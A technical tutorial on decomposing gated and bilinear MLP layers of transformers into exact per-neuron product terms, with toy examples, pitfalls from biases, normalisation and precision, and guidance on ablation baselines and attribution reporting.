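# Splitting bilinear and gated MLP layers into exact product terms, and attributing model behaviour to single terms

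## Gated and bilinear MLP layers

Mechanistic interpretability uses a trained neural network's weights and internal values to explain how it produces its outputs. Much of the field concerns transformers, the architecture behind nearly all large language models. A transformer alternates attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, with MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons), which work on one position at a time. The MLP layers hold about two thirds of the parameters, and researchers have found them harder to interpret than the attention layers. In most recent open models, each hidden neuron of an MLP layer multiplies two numbers, scales a fixed vector by the product, and adds the result to the layer's output. The output is therefore exactly a sum with one term per neuron, and researchers use these terms to investigate which neurons account for a particular behaviour.

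### The residual stream

A transformer first turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, its embedding. Each layer then computes something from the vector at that position and adds the result back to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. After the last layer, a matrix turns the stream into logits, one score for each token that could come next.

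Layers only add to the residual stream, so the input to a late layer is an exact sum of parts, each from a known source such as the embedding, a given attention head, or the MLP in layer 5. A layer reads the stream through a matrix, which acts on each part separately. Whatever a layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer writes its negative.

Normalisation makes the parts of the stream not quite independent, because before a layer reads the stream, the model rescales it by a factor that depends on the whole vector. Elhage and colleagues set this aside, reasoning that once the factor is known, the rest of the operation folds into the neighbouring weights. They also left out MLP layers and studied attention-only models, because they had had much less success in understanding MLPs.

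### From the standard layer to the gated one

A standard MLP layer computes y = D φ(Wx), where x is the (normalised) residual stream at one position. The matrix W has one row w_i for each hidden neuron, and the neuron first computes the dot product w_i·x. The function φ then acts elementwise, on each of these numbers separately. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The matrix D maps the resulting neuron values back to a vector the size of the residual stream.

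A gated layer adds a second reading of the same input:

y = D(φ(Wx) ⊙ Vx)

The symbol ⊙ means entrywise multiplication. Neuron i has a gate value g_i = w_i·x and an up value u_i = v_i·x. It adds φ(g_i)u_i d_i to the layer's output, where d_i, the neuron's write vector, is the i-th column of D. Papers often swap the letters W and V, applying φ to Vx instead of Wx.

Dauphin and colleagues built the original Gated Linear Unit (GLU) for convolutional language models and also suggested leaving out the nonlinearity. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) set out the family that current models draw on, whose members differ only in φ. The last two columns below show the calculation for one neuron, first with an input that gives a gate value of 2 and an up value of −3, then with the same input with its sign reversed.

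| Layer | φ(z) | Neuron's value at g = 2, u = −3 | Neuron's value at g = −2, u = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLU | sigmoid(z), a smooth step from 0 to 1 | −2.64 | 0.36 |
| ReGLU | max(0, z) | −6 | 0 |
| GEGLU | GELU: z times the normal distribution function at z | −5.86 | −0.14 |
| SwiGLU | Swish, also called SiLU: z · sigmoid(z) | −5.28 | −0.72 |
| Bilinear | z itself | −6 | −6 |

SwiGLU and GEGLU nearly shut a neuron off when its gate value is well below zero. A bilinear neuron doesn't do this, because it simply multiplies two linear projections of the input. Negating the input flips the sign of both projections, so the output stays the same, and doubling the input quadruples the output. Swapping W and V also leaves the output of a bilinear neuron unchanged, so "gate" and "up" are only labels there. In a SwiGLU layer, the swap would produce a different function.

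### Why the nonlinearity blocks tracing, and Sharkey's proposal

Suppose the input has two parts, x = a + b, where a comes from an attention head and b from the embedding. The dot product splits into one term for each part, w·x = w·a + w·b, but applying a ReLU makes the effect of a depend on b. If w·a is 3, the neuron's value is 2 when w·b is −1 and 0 when w·b is −4, so a has no fixed contribution. In a real model the input has dozens of parts, and the effect of each depends on the rest. *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024) describes the interactions that a nonlinearity creates as typically "of all orders", meaning that they involve pairs of input features, triples, quadruples and so on.

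Sharkey (2023) put the difficulty another way in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*. Any elementwise nonlinearity can be rewritten as a multiplication, φ(Wx) = m(x) ⊙ Wx, where the "modifier vector" m(x) has entries φ(w_i·x)/(w_i·x). With ReLU, these entries are ones and zeros that mark which neurons are on. A rule that gave m(x) in terms of the input's parts would explain how the layer builds its outputs. But in general, getting m(x) requires first running the layer, then dividing the nonlinearity's output by its input.

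Sharkey's proposal was to use layers in which the modifier is itself linear. In a bilinear layer the hidden values are Wx ⊙ Vx, so Wx plays the part of m(x), and for x = a + b each neuron's value multiplies out into four pieces:

(w·a)(v·a) + (w·a)(v·b) + (w·b)(v·a) + (w·b)(v·b)

Changing b does not affect the first piece. Each of the other pieces can be traced to the exact pair of parts that produced it, and no piece combines three parts. Sharkey used this to extend the framework of Elhage and colleagues to a one-layer transformer with an MLP. In his expansion, the embedding can reach the MLP directly on both readings, or through an attention head on one or both. Each route has its own term.

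The same expansion applies to the individual entries of x. Neuron i's value is the sum of w_ij v_ik x_j x_k over all pairs of entries j and k. The products w_ij v_ik form a three-way table of numbers (a third-order tensor). Multiplying in D gives a table that completely describes the layer and can be computed from the weights without using any data. The layer is called "bilinear" because it has two input slots and is linear in each. The same x fills both slots, so the layer is a quadratic function of x. Adding constant offsets to the two readings also introduces linear and constant terms.

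The full table for a bilinear layer describes it completely but can be unwieldy. In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model with a 512-dimensional stream and 2,048 hidden neurons per layer. The full table for one such layer would have about 134 million entries, while the three weight matrices have 3.1 million. The matrices store the table in factored form, as a sum of simple pieces, one per hidden neuron. Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026) call such pieces rank-one terms in *Tensor Methods for Language Models*. The same table can also be split in other ways, and Pearce and colleagues prefer eigenvectors to neurons.

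A SwiGLU neuron's value is sigmoid(g_i) · g_i · u_i, which is the bilinear product g_i · u_i times a number between 0 and 1. Once the model has run on a given text, that number is known and the neuron's share of the output can be computed exactly. It can't be computed from the weights alone, and because it depends on the whole input through g_i, the neuron's value no longer splits cleanly into pairwise terms. This is the same circularity Sharkey describes, limited here to the sigmoid factor.

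### What dropping the nonlinearity costs

A layer that is easy to analyse is of little use if the model performs poorly. Shazeer provided the first evidence that gated and bilinear layers perform well, though he tested them for reasons unrelated to interpretability. He trained versions of the T5 base model, a 12-layer encoder and decoder, to fill in missing stretches of text. Gated layers have three matrices where standard ones have two, so he cut their hidden width from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep parameters and computation equal. After 524,288 steps, the log-perplexity on held-out text (lower is better) was 1.677 with ReLU, 1.648 with the bilinear layer, 1.636 with SwiGLU and 1.633 with GEGLU.

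So the bilinear model kept roughly two thirds of the gain over ReLU without any nonlinearity in the MLP. The remaining gap of 0.012 to 0.015 is small but probably real, given that shorter runs of the same models varied by 0.003 to 0.010. After fine-tuning, the bilinear model scored lower than SwiGLU on the SuperGLUE language tests (73.81 against 74.56) but higher on exact matches in the SQuAD question-answering set (83.82 against 83.42). Shazeer offered no explanation for why gating helps and credited "divine benevolence". Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, have since attributed the benefit mainly to faster optimisation, based on a theory of two-layer networks and experiments on models such as GPT-2.

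All of this evidence comes from small models. Sharkey estimated that Shazeer's models had about 120 million parameters and noted that, to his knowledge, nobody had checked larger ones. Pearce and colleagues used even smaller models, with six layers and about 30 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. Their SwiGLU model reached the bilinear model's final loss in 6% fewer passes over the data. When both models trained for the same amount of time, the difference nearly disappeared (1.337 against 1.336), though they warn that faster code for either layer could change that result.

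Riggs (2026) scaled up to about 500 million parameters, training four models on FineWeb, a large collection of web text. The models paired SwiGLU and bilinear MLPs with standard and bilinear attention. Bilinear attention drops the softmax that normally turns attention scores into weights. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) defines it as multiplying two linear attention patterns entry by entry. The fully "tensor" variant, with both the MLP and attention replaced, needed about 4% more batches of data to reach a loss of 3.0. Almost all of that increase came from changing the attention, since swapping SwiGLU for the bilinear MLP made almost no difference.

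Riggs heavily qualifies the figure. Softmax attention ran much faster on his hardware because it has specially optimised code, and he corrected for this by treating the two kinds of attention as equally fast per step. His bilinear-attention models also had about 10% more parameters. In earlier runs at the size of GPT-2 small, the tensor variants did much worse, which he attributes to a codebase tuned for softmax attention at exactly that size. He estimates that the tensor variant is between 15% worse and 10% better. He has not measured how the gap changes with scale, and four runs at one size cannot show this. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* describes bilinear transformers as performing comparably to standard ones, but it cites Riggs and the smaller experiments, so its evidence also comes from models much smaller than frontier models.

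A trained SwiGLU model can be converted into a bilinear one by gradually making its gate linear. Swish has a version with an adjustable parameter, z · sigmoid(βz). At β = 1 it is the usual SwiGLU gate. At β = 0 the sigmoid equals one half, so the gate is linear and the other weights can absorb the factor of one half. Pearce and colleagues used this to convert TinyLlama-1.1B, which had been trained on 3 trillion tokens. They lowered β steadily to zero over 120 million tokens of FineWeb, then trained for another 280 million. They also trained a comparison model on the same 400 million tokens without changing β, to separate the effect of removing the nonlinearity from that of the new data. The converted model's final loss was about 0.05 higher than the comparison model's, or roughly 5% in perplexity, and the gap was still shrinking when training ended.

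The conversion used 400 million tokens, about a hundredth of one percent of the original training, and ran on a single graphics processor. It was tried with only one schedule on one fairly small model. Removing the nonlinearity gradually may not matter. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce and colleagues removed it at once in one run and gradually in another, and both runs, of about 105 million tokens each, finished at the same loss. A more serious limitation is that the converted TinyLlama has new weights, so a mechanism found in them need not exist in the original. Anyone who wants to explain what the original does would have to check for the mechanism there.

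### Which models use which layer

The vast majority of deployed open models use gated MLP layers that keep the nonlinearity. Lyu and colleagues call SwiGLU the default feed-forward block (another name for the MLP layer) of modern language models. LLaMA, Mistral, Mixtral, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 all use it. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) also lists the dense Qwen3 models as using SwiGLU, and Google's Gemma and the later T5 v1.1 as using GEGLU. Bilinear layers appear in research models, most of which were trained by the people who wanted to interpret them.

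Results that need only each neuron's two readings and its write vector on a particular input apply to Qwen3 and Mistral without modification. The third-order tensor, the exact split into pairs of input parts, and the eigenvectors computed from weights alone require a bilinear model. To use them on a SwiGLU model, a researcher must first convert it to a bilinear one, as with TinyLlama, and the results then describe the converted model.

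## Writing the layer's output as a sum of product terms

The matrix formula y = D(φ(Wx) ⊙ Vx) already contains the sum. Let h be the vector that D multiplies, so that h_i = φ(g_i)u_i is neuron i's value. Multiplying a matrix by a vector adds up the matrix's columns, each weighted by the matching entry of the vector. The columns of D are the write vectors, so

y = Dh = Σ_i h_i d_i = Σ_i φ(g_i) u_i d_i

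Each summand is one neuron's product term. The derivation requires only that D is linear, so it holds for any φ, and SwiGLU, GEGLU and bilinear layers all have the same form. Ungated layers can also be written as a sum over neurons. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2023) treats each neuron of a standard MLP as a coefficient times a fixed "subvalue" vector. In a gated layer, the coefficient is a product. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) defines a single SwiGLU neuron this way, and *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) writes out the sum and treats each term as one neuron's contribution to the residual stream.

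A product term is a vector with hundreds or thousands of entries, which makes two terms hard to compare. Projecting onto a readout direction q turns each one into a single number:

q·y = Σ_i φ(g_i) u_i (q·d_i)

The factor q·d_i is the neuron's readout weight. It depends only on the model's weights and q, and computing Dᵀq gives it for every neuron. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) sets q to the main direction in which a model's internal states differ between paired true and false sentences. The projected terms then add up to the amount the layer writes towards "true" or "false".

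### A toy layer

Take a bilinear layer with three neurons and the input x = (2, 1).

| Neuron | w | v | Readout weight | Gate value g | Up value u | Projected term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | −2 | 1 | 3 | −6 |

The terms sum to 3, which is the layer's output along q. SwiGLU with the same weights multiplies each term by sigmoid(g_i), which is less than 1. The terms become 5.3, 2.9 and −4.4, which sum to 3.8.

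"Exact" means that the terms add up to the layer's output at this input, but the terms can change at other inputs. At x = (2, −1) the bilinear terms are −6, 3 and 2, so neuron 1, which raised the readout most at the previous input, now lowers it by 6. Showing that neuron 1 raises the readout in general would require checking many inputs.

The sum also doesn't show which terms caused which effects. In the toy layer, neurons 1 and 3 cancel along q, so neuron 2 accounts for the whole output in that direction. But the write vectors of neurons 1 and 3 may differ considerably in other directions, so both neurons may still affect later layers, which read the whole vector. A sum over groups of neurons is just as exact as a sum over single neurons. *Disentangling Representation Evolution in Transformers through Directional Decomposition* (He, Zhang and Yan, 2026) divides the hidden neurons of a gated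 MLP into groups and writes the output as a sum over those groups. The same function can be written exactly in other ways too.

Neurons are best compared by their full terms in the sum, because a ranking by h_i alone depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale. Multiplying a neuron's up weights by a positive constant and dividing its write vector by the same constant leaves its term unchanged for every input, as *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out for SwiGLU. If neuron 1 had v = (0, 2) and a readout weight of 1.5, its value would be 4 instead of 2, but its projected term would still be 6.

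### Splitting a term by source

The four-piece expansion of a bilinear neuron for x = a + b extends to any number of sources. If r_s is the part of the input that came from source s, so that x = Σ_s r_s, the neuron's value is

g_i u_i = Σ_s Σ_t (w_i·r_s)(v_i·r_t)

In each piece, source s supplies the gate reading and source t the up reading. Suppose the toy input is the sum of (2, 0) from source a and (0, 1) from source b. Neuron 2 has gate readings of 2 from a and 1 from b, and up readings of 2 and −1. Its four pieces are 4, −2, 2 and −1, which add up to its value of 3. The next table shows the pieces for all three neurons, multiplied by the neurons' readout weights.

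| Neuron | a on both | a on gate, b on up | b on gate, a on up | b on both | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | −2 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −2 | −6 |
| Whole layer | 4 | 4 | −2 | −3 | 3 |

Neuron 1 behaves like an AND gate. Its whole term comes from multiplying source a's contribution by source b's, so it would write nothing if either source were missing. Neuron 2 writes 3 in total. Source a alone contributes 4, source b alone contributes −1, and the two mixed pieces cancel.

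"Gate" and "up" are interchangeable labels in a bilinear layer, so nothing in the function distinguishes the −2 from the 2, and it would be a mistake to read them as two opposing effects. Pearce and colleagues avoid this mistake by keeping only the symmetric part of each neuron's table of products w_ij v_ik. The rest always gives zero because the same x fills both slots. For neuron 2, the symmetric part is x₁² − x₂², which has no x₁x₂ term.

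Sharkey stopped at one layer and left deeper models as "lengthy exercises for the reader". They are lengthy because there are so many pairs. In a model with 12 attention heads per layer, the sixth MLP layer takes input from 72 heads, five earlier MLP layers and the embedding. Those 78 sources make 3,081 pairs for every neuron, even after merging the two orders of each mixed pair. Summing over the neurons first, as in the bottom row of the table, leaves a manageable set of 3,081 numbers for the whole layer, but no longer shows how much each neuron contributed.

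### SwiGLU and frozen gates

In a SwiGLU layer the sum over neurons stays exact, but the sum over source pairs picks up the sigmoid factor:

h_i = sigmoid(g_i) Σ_s Σ_t (w_i·r_s)(v_i·r_t)

A change in any source therefore alters every piece. With SwiGLU, neuron 2 of the toy layer has the factor sigmoid(3) = 0.95, and its pieces are 3.81, −1.91, 1.91 and −0.95, which add up to its true value, 2.86. Removing source b lowers the gate value to 2 and the factor to 0.88, so the piece in which a supplies both readings falls to 3.52. In the bilinear layer, that piece is 4 with or without b.

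Freezing the factor means recording sigmoid(g_i) during the run and treating it as a constant afterwards. The layer then splits into pairwise terms, as a bilinear layer does, and the terms still add up to the real output at the recorded input. They are unreliable for predicting the effect of changing a source, because the real factor would change too. The sigmoid hardly changes when the gate value drops from 6 to 5 (0.998 to 0.993), but it falls from 0.50 to 0.27 when the gate value drops from 0 to −1, so the frozen terms are most reliable for neurons with large positive gate values.

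Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, instead froze the entire gate output φ(g_i) and let only the up reading vary. This makes the neuron's value linear in the input and gives each source a single share, φ(g_i)(v_i·r_s). For neuron 2, source a gets 5.72 and source b gets −2.86. The shares again add up to 2.86, but they don't account for a also supplying two thirds of the gate value. Both ways of freezing the neuron are exact at this input, but they give the sources different credit.

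Golden applied the idea to whole networks by also freezing the attention pattern and the divisor in each normalisation step. For a given text, the model's final output vector then equals a sum of terms, each a matrix times one token's embedding. In Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models, the error was about one millionth of the output's spread. As Golden stresses, the matrices reproduce the output only at the text that produced them and fail even at nearby inputs. Since even a highly nonlinear language model has an exact linear description at any single input, an exact description of one neuron at one input is weak evidence about how that neuron works.

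### What breaks the sum in a real model

On paper the identity can't fail. In code it often does, usually because the formula leaves out something that the model computes.

**Biases.** Some layers add constants to their linear maps. *Same Function, Different Gradients* gives the full SwiGLU term, in which the gate and up biases sit inside the two readings:

y = b_down + Σ_i φ(w_i·x + b_gate,i)(v_i·x + b_up,i) d_i

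The first two kinds of bias therefore belong to individual neurons, but the down-projection's bias does not, so it needs its own entry in the sum.

For the split by source, Pearce and colleagues append a 1 to x and each bias to the matching row of weights. The bias then acts as one more source and pairs with all the others. In a bilinear layer, pairing it with x gives linear terms, and pairing the two biases with each other gives a constant. With an up bias of 1, neuron 2 in the toy layer would be 6 instead of 3, and the extra 3 is its gate value times the bias.

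Many current models avoid the issue: *Prox* (2026) writes the standard SwiGLU layer with three matrices and no biases.

**Normalisation before the layer.** The x in the formula is the normalised stream, so using the raw stream gives wrong gate and up values. Most recent models use RMSNorm, which divides the stream by its root mean square (RMS) and multiplies each entry by a learned gain. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean and may add a bias.

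The next matrix can absorb the norm's gain and bias. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) describes how to do this for LayerNorm by adding the next weight matrix times the norm's bias to the next layer's bias, then scaling the matrix's columns by the gain. TransformerLens, a software library for interpretability, does this by default when it loads a model, so a layer with no biases in its original files can have gate and up biases after loading. The library also centres the matrices that write to the residual stream, so write vectors from the processed model may not match outputs recorded from the original.

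No matrix can absorb the division by the RMS. This doesn't affect the sum over neurons, which starts from the normalised vector, but a split by source has to divide every source by the RMS of the whole stream, which depends on all of them. Suppose (2, 1) in the toy example were the raw stream, with a gain of 1. Dividing both readings by its RMS, √2.5, changes the projected terms to 2.4, 1.2 and −2.4. The piece in which source a supplies both readings, summed over the layer, becomes 1.6. Removing source b would lower the RMS to √2 and raise this piece to 2, although the piece contains nothing from b. Pairwise pieces in a bilinear model are therefore independent of the other sources only while the RMS stays fixed.

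**Normalisation after the layer.** Google's Gemma-2 models normalise twice, once before the MLP and again before adding its output to the stream. What reaches the stream is

(1 + γ) ⊙ y / rms(y)

where γ is the stored weight of the second norm, so the gain is 1 + γ and not γ. To recover a neuron's real contribution, multiply its write vector entry by entry by 1 + γ, then divide by the RMS of the layer's full output. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) carries the gain and RMS into each term in the same way for Gemma-2's attention layers.

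The terms still add up exactly to the layer's output, but each is now divided by the same number, which depends on all of them. Doubling every neuron's value would barely change the layer's contribution to the stream.

Vicidomini tested whether the outputs of the attention and MLP layers in a block (one attention layer plus one MLP layer) added up to the change in the stream across that block. The median relative error was 0.94 when he read the outputs before the second norm and 8 × 10⁻⁸ when he read them after it.

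This mistake is easy to make because the component called "post_attention_layernorm" normalises the attention layer's output in Gemma-2 but the MLP's input in Llama and Qwen. Vicidomini's code checks whether a model has norms both before and after the feed-forward layer, rather than relying on the name.

Recording the output of the gate projection gives g_i, not φ(g_i). Multiplying g_i by the up value gives the product for a bilinear layer, which is wrong if the model uses SwiGLU. The error is small when g_i is large and positive, but severe when g_i is clearly negative, because φ(g_i) should then be close to zero. The safest place to record h_i is at the input of the down-projection, after the model has multiplied the two values.

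In a mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer contains many smaller MLPs (the experts), and a router picks a few of them for each token. The layer's output is the sum of the chosen experts' outputs, each multiplied by a router weight. Each neuron's term must therefore include its expert's router weight, and only neurons in the chosen experts have terms. Vicidomini's whole-block check passed on two such models from the Granite family, with an error of 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. Those models also multiply layer outputs by a fixed constant before adding them to the stream, so the terms must include that constant too. The router may send two tokens to different experts, in which case the tokens have no common list of terms to compare.

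Models usually run in 16-bit formats, which keep only two or three significant decimal digits. The worst errors come from subtracting the stream before the layer from the stream after it. In the common bfloat16 format, the representable numbers near 300 are 2 apart, so if an entry of the stream is 300 and the layer adds 0.4, the result rounds back to 300 and the subtraction gives zero. Vicidomini ran his checks in 32-bit arithmetic (float32) because the identity failed spuriously in lower precision. In Golden's whole-model reconstruction, the relative error was about 10⁻⁶ in float32 and 10⁻³ in float16.

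### Checking the sum

A check against the model's own output catches nearly all of these mistakes, and it takes a few lines of code:

1. Load the model in float32 and run it on a varied set of texts. At each layer and token, record the normalised input x and the layer's output at the point where it joins the stream.
2. Compute each g_i and u_i from x and the weights, including any biases. Apply φ to the gate value, multiply, and compare the results with the recorded input to the down-projection.
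3. Add up the terms h_i d_i and the down-projection's bias. Apply any later norm, router weight or constant multiplier.
4. Divide the length of the difference between this sum and the recorded output by the length of the recorded output. Look at the median over tokens and layers, then at the worst cases.
5. Repeat the comparison along the readout direction, which tests the readout weights as well.

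Step 2 computes h_i from x because a script that took h_i from the model and multiplied it by D would test only the down-projection and miss an error in the gate or the input norm.

In float32, the relative error should be about 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶. Vicidomini's block-level check gave a median of about 10⁻⁷, and his more elaborate identity for Gemma-2, which runs through the gate, the up reading and the second norm, matched to within 5 × 10⁻⁷. A float16 run may be off by 10⁻³ even if the formula is correct. An error of 0.1 or more almost certainly means that the formula is missing something. Values in between are ambiguous in a 16-bit run, but repeating the check in float32 can resolve them, because rounding error shrinks by a factor of a thousand or more while the error from a missing bias or gain does not shrink.

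A few relative errors can be large even when the code is right. Vicidomini used the median because some blocks add almost nothing to the stream, and dividing by a number near zero inflates the ratio. In his tests this happened at one block, which he left out of the analysis. The same problem arises with projected sums when thousands of positive and negative terms nearly cancel along q, because a tiny rounding error can then be large relative to the total. It is better to divide the error by the sum of the terms' absolute values, which in the toy layer means dividing by 15 rather than 3.

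## Measuring each term's contribution against an ablated baseline

In the toy layer, the terms 6, 3 and −6 are what each neuron adds to the output at x = (2, 1). To measure how much a term matters, researchers run the model again with part of it removed or replaced, which is called ablation. Ablating a neuron shows how the output changes without it. A separate test is to ablate an earlier part of the model, such as an attention head, and compare each neuron's term across the two runs to see which neurons pass on that part's effect.

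Ablating a neuron and ablating a source that feeds it can change the readout in opposite directions. Setting neuron 2's value to zero lowers the readout by 3. Removing source b, which supplied the (0, 1) in the input, raises neuron 2's term from 3 to 4. So neuron 2 raises the readout overall, but b lowers it by 1 through neuron 2, an effect that ablating neurons one at a time would not reveal.

### Baselines for removing a neuron

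To ablate neuron i, a researcher replaces its value h_i with a baseline value h_i′ and leaves the rest of the layer unchanged. The layer's output along the readout direction q then falls by (h_i − h_i′)(q·d_i), so the measured contribution depends on the choice of h_i′. In the table's toy example, the reference data are the two inputs (2, 1) and (2, −1). The three terms are 6, 3 and −6 at the first input and −6, 3 and 2 at the second.

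| Baseline | What replaces the neuron's value | Question it answers | Contributions at (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | What does the output lose if the neuron writes nothing? | 6, 3, −6 |
| Mean | Its average over the reference data | What does the output lose if the neuron writes its usual amount whatever the input? | 6, 0, −4 |
| Resampled | Its value on a randomly drawn input | What does the output lose if the neuron responds to an unrelated input? | 0, 0, 0 or 12, 0, −8, depending on the draw |
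| Patched | Its value on one chosen, contrasting input | How much of the neuron's effect comes from the difference between these two inputs? | 12, 0, −8, with (2, −1) as the contrast |

Zero is the simplest baseline, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that it need not be a neutral value for the model. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which ablates attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its average and its deviation from that average on the current input. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. Neuron 2 writes 3 on both reference inputs, so its contribution is 3 under zero ablation and 0 under mean ablation. Both numbers are correct, since the model may depend on that constant 3, but the 3 can't explain why the model treats the two inputs differently.

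The two baselines therefore differ by the neuron's average term, and they agree when that average is near zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) found that their effects had correlations of 0.988 to 0.999 in five models with near-zero averages, but only 0.541 in GPT-2. For this reason, some studies, such as *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), repeat their ablations with several baselines. *Thinking Sparks!* kept zero ablation partly because the versions of mean ablation it tried barely distinguished between groups of heads. It treats a large effect only as evidence that the model depends on those heads when tested by removing them completely.

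To resample, *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) draws an independent input and copies its activations position by position, up to the length of the shorter text. Averaged over many draws, the loss at the layer's own output equals the loss from mean ablation, because that output is linear in h_i. The two methods differ on average only after later layers have processed the result. A resampled value always comes from a real input, while the mean may be a value the neuron never takes. The paper also defines optimal ablation, which replaces the component with the constant that minimizes the model's loss.

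The names for these ablations aren't standard. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* uses "counterfactual ablation" for copying a value from a matched, contrasting input and keeps "resample ablation" for random draws. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* and *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) use "resample ablation" for both.

Patching can go in two directions: noising copies a value from the contrasting run into the clean run to show what breaks the behaviour, and denoising copies a clean value into the contrasting run to show what restores it. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score responses, labels these tests of necessity and sufficiency, respectively. It recommends zero ablation when no contrasting prompt is available, but warns that zeros push the model outside its normal activations. Measured at the layer's own output, noising and denoising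 give the same number for a whole neuron, but different numbers when a researcher patches only the gate value or only the up value.

Mean ablation of a gated neuron also requires choosing where to take the average. Zeroing the gate output, the up value or their product always gives zero, but averaging the product differs from averaging the gate output and up value separately and then multiplying. On the two reference inputs, neuron 3 has gate outputs of 1 and −1 and up values of 3 and 1. Its products are 3 and −1, which average to 1. The separate averages are 0 and 2, and their product is 0. The difference between the two results is the covariance of the gate output and up value over the reference data, so it is largest for neurons where the two rise and fall together. A study that uses mean ablation on gated neurons should therefore state which quantity it averaged.

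### Which terms carry a change from earlier in the model

To find which neurons pass on the effect of an earlier component, we run the model once normally and once with that component ablated, and record every neuron's value in both runs. Neuron i's contribution is again (h_i − h_i′)(q·d_i), but h_i′ is now the neuron's value in the ablated run, and all the neurons change together. The contributions add up exactly to the change in the layer's output along q.

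Removing source b from the toy input leaves the baseline x′ = (2, 0).

| Neuron | Clean term | Baseline term | Contribution | Share of the net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 | +6 | −600% |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | −1 | 100% |
| 3 | −6 | 0 | −6 | 600% |
| Whole layer | 3 | 4 | −1 | 100% |

In a real model, the baseline readings must come from an ablated run. Subtracting the missing component's share from the clean readings isn't enough, because removing the component also changes the RMS that divides everything else. A bias on the down-projection is the same in both runs, so it cancels in the difference. In Gemma-2, which also normalises the MLP's output, each run's terms must be divided by that run's own output RMS. In a mixture-of-experts model, the ablation may lead the router to choose different experts. If only one run uses an expert, that expert's neurons count as zero in the other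 run.

### Percentages fail when terms cancel

The percentages in the table are useless, even though they add up to 100. Neurons 1 and 3 made large changes in opposite directions, so each contribution is divided by a total change of only −1. Neuron 1 raised the readout by 6 and gets −600%. Neuron 2 made the smallest contribution and gets 100%, so someone could truthfully write that it alone accounts for the entire change.

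Small differences in the model can then change the percentages completely. With SwiGLU and the same weights, the contributions are 5.28, −0.67 and −4.39, fairly close to the bilinear ones. But the net change is +0.23, so the shares become roughly 2,270%, −290% and −1,880%.

It is better to report the signed contributions in the readout's own units, such as logits, together with the positive total (+6), the negative total (−7) and the net (−1). Dividing each contribution by the sum of the absolute values, which is 13 here, gives unitless shares of +46%, −8% and −46%. No share can exceed 100% in size. The size of the net change divided by the same sum shows how much the contributions cancel. This ratio is 1/13, or about 8%, in the toy layer. When it is close to 100%, nearly all the contributions have the same sign and ordinary percentages are safe to use.

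Cancellation also makes it easy to underestimate how many neurons matter. In a layer with thousands of positive and negative contributions, many small sets of neurons will add up to nearly the net change by chance. A claim that 20 neurons explain 95% of the net change means little unless the researcher chose them by a rule that doesn't depend on that total, such as taking the largest absolute contributions first. In the toy layer, that rule gives a running total of 6 after neuron 1, 0 after neuron 3, and −1 only after neuron 2 is added.

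The same problem affects patching scores that divide by a clean difference. *reward-lens* divides each effect by the gap between the scores of the preferred and the rejected response, so 1.0 means the patch eliminated the preference. This works when the gap is large, but when the scores are nearly tied, a trivial effect can look very large, and a few such prompts can dominate an average over a dataset. Averaging the effects first and dividing afterwards is safer. Averaging signed contributions can also hide a neuron's effect. Neuron 1's term is 6 at (2, 1) and −6 at (2, −1), so its mean over these inputs is zero. Reporting the mean absolute contribution next to the signed mean would reveal the effect.

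### Splitting a contribution between the gate and up values

A neuron's value is a product, so it can change because the gate value changed, because the up value changed, or because both did. Write the clean readings of a bilinear neuron as g = g′ + Δg and u = u′ + Δu, where the primes mark the baseline. Multiplying out and subtracting g′u′ gives

h_i − h_i′ = Δg u′ + g′ Δu + Δg Δu

Δg u′ is the change from the gate value alone, and g′ Δu is the change from the up value alone. The interaction term, Δg Δu, is zero if either value stays the same.

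For neuron 2, the gate value rises from 2 to 3 and the up value falls from 2 to 1, so the product changes by −1. This change splits into 2, −2 and −1, which equal the source pieces with b on the gate only, on the up reading only, and on both. The pieces match in this way when the layer is bilinear and its input loses one source but keeps the same RMS. The difference formula works for any two runs.

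With a nonlinear gate, the change in the gate's output replaces Δg:

h_i − h_i′ = Δφ(g) u′ + φ(g′) Δu + Δφ(g) Δu

Here Δφ(g) means φ(g) − φ(g′), not φ(Δg). For neuron 2 with SwiGLU, φ(3) − φ(2) is 1.10, while φ(1) is 0.73. The three parts are 2.19, −1.76 and −1.10, which add up to the neuron's change of −0.67.

Ablating thousands of components separately is slow, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients. A gradient taken at a single point misses the interaction between g and u. For bilinear neuron 2, the gradient at the clean run gives an estimated change of u Δg + g Δu = −2, and the gradient at the baseline gives 0. The true change is −1, the average of the two estimates. This average is exact for any bilinear neuron.

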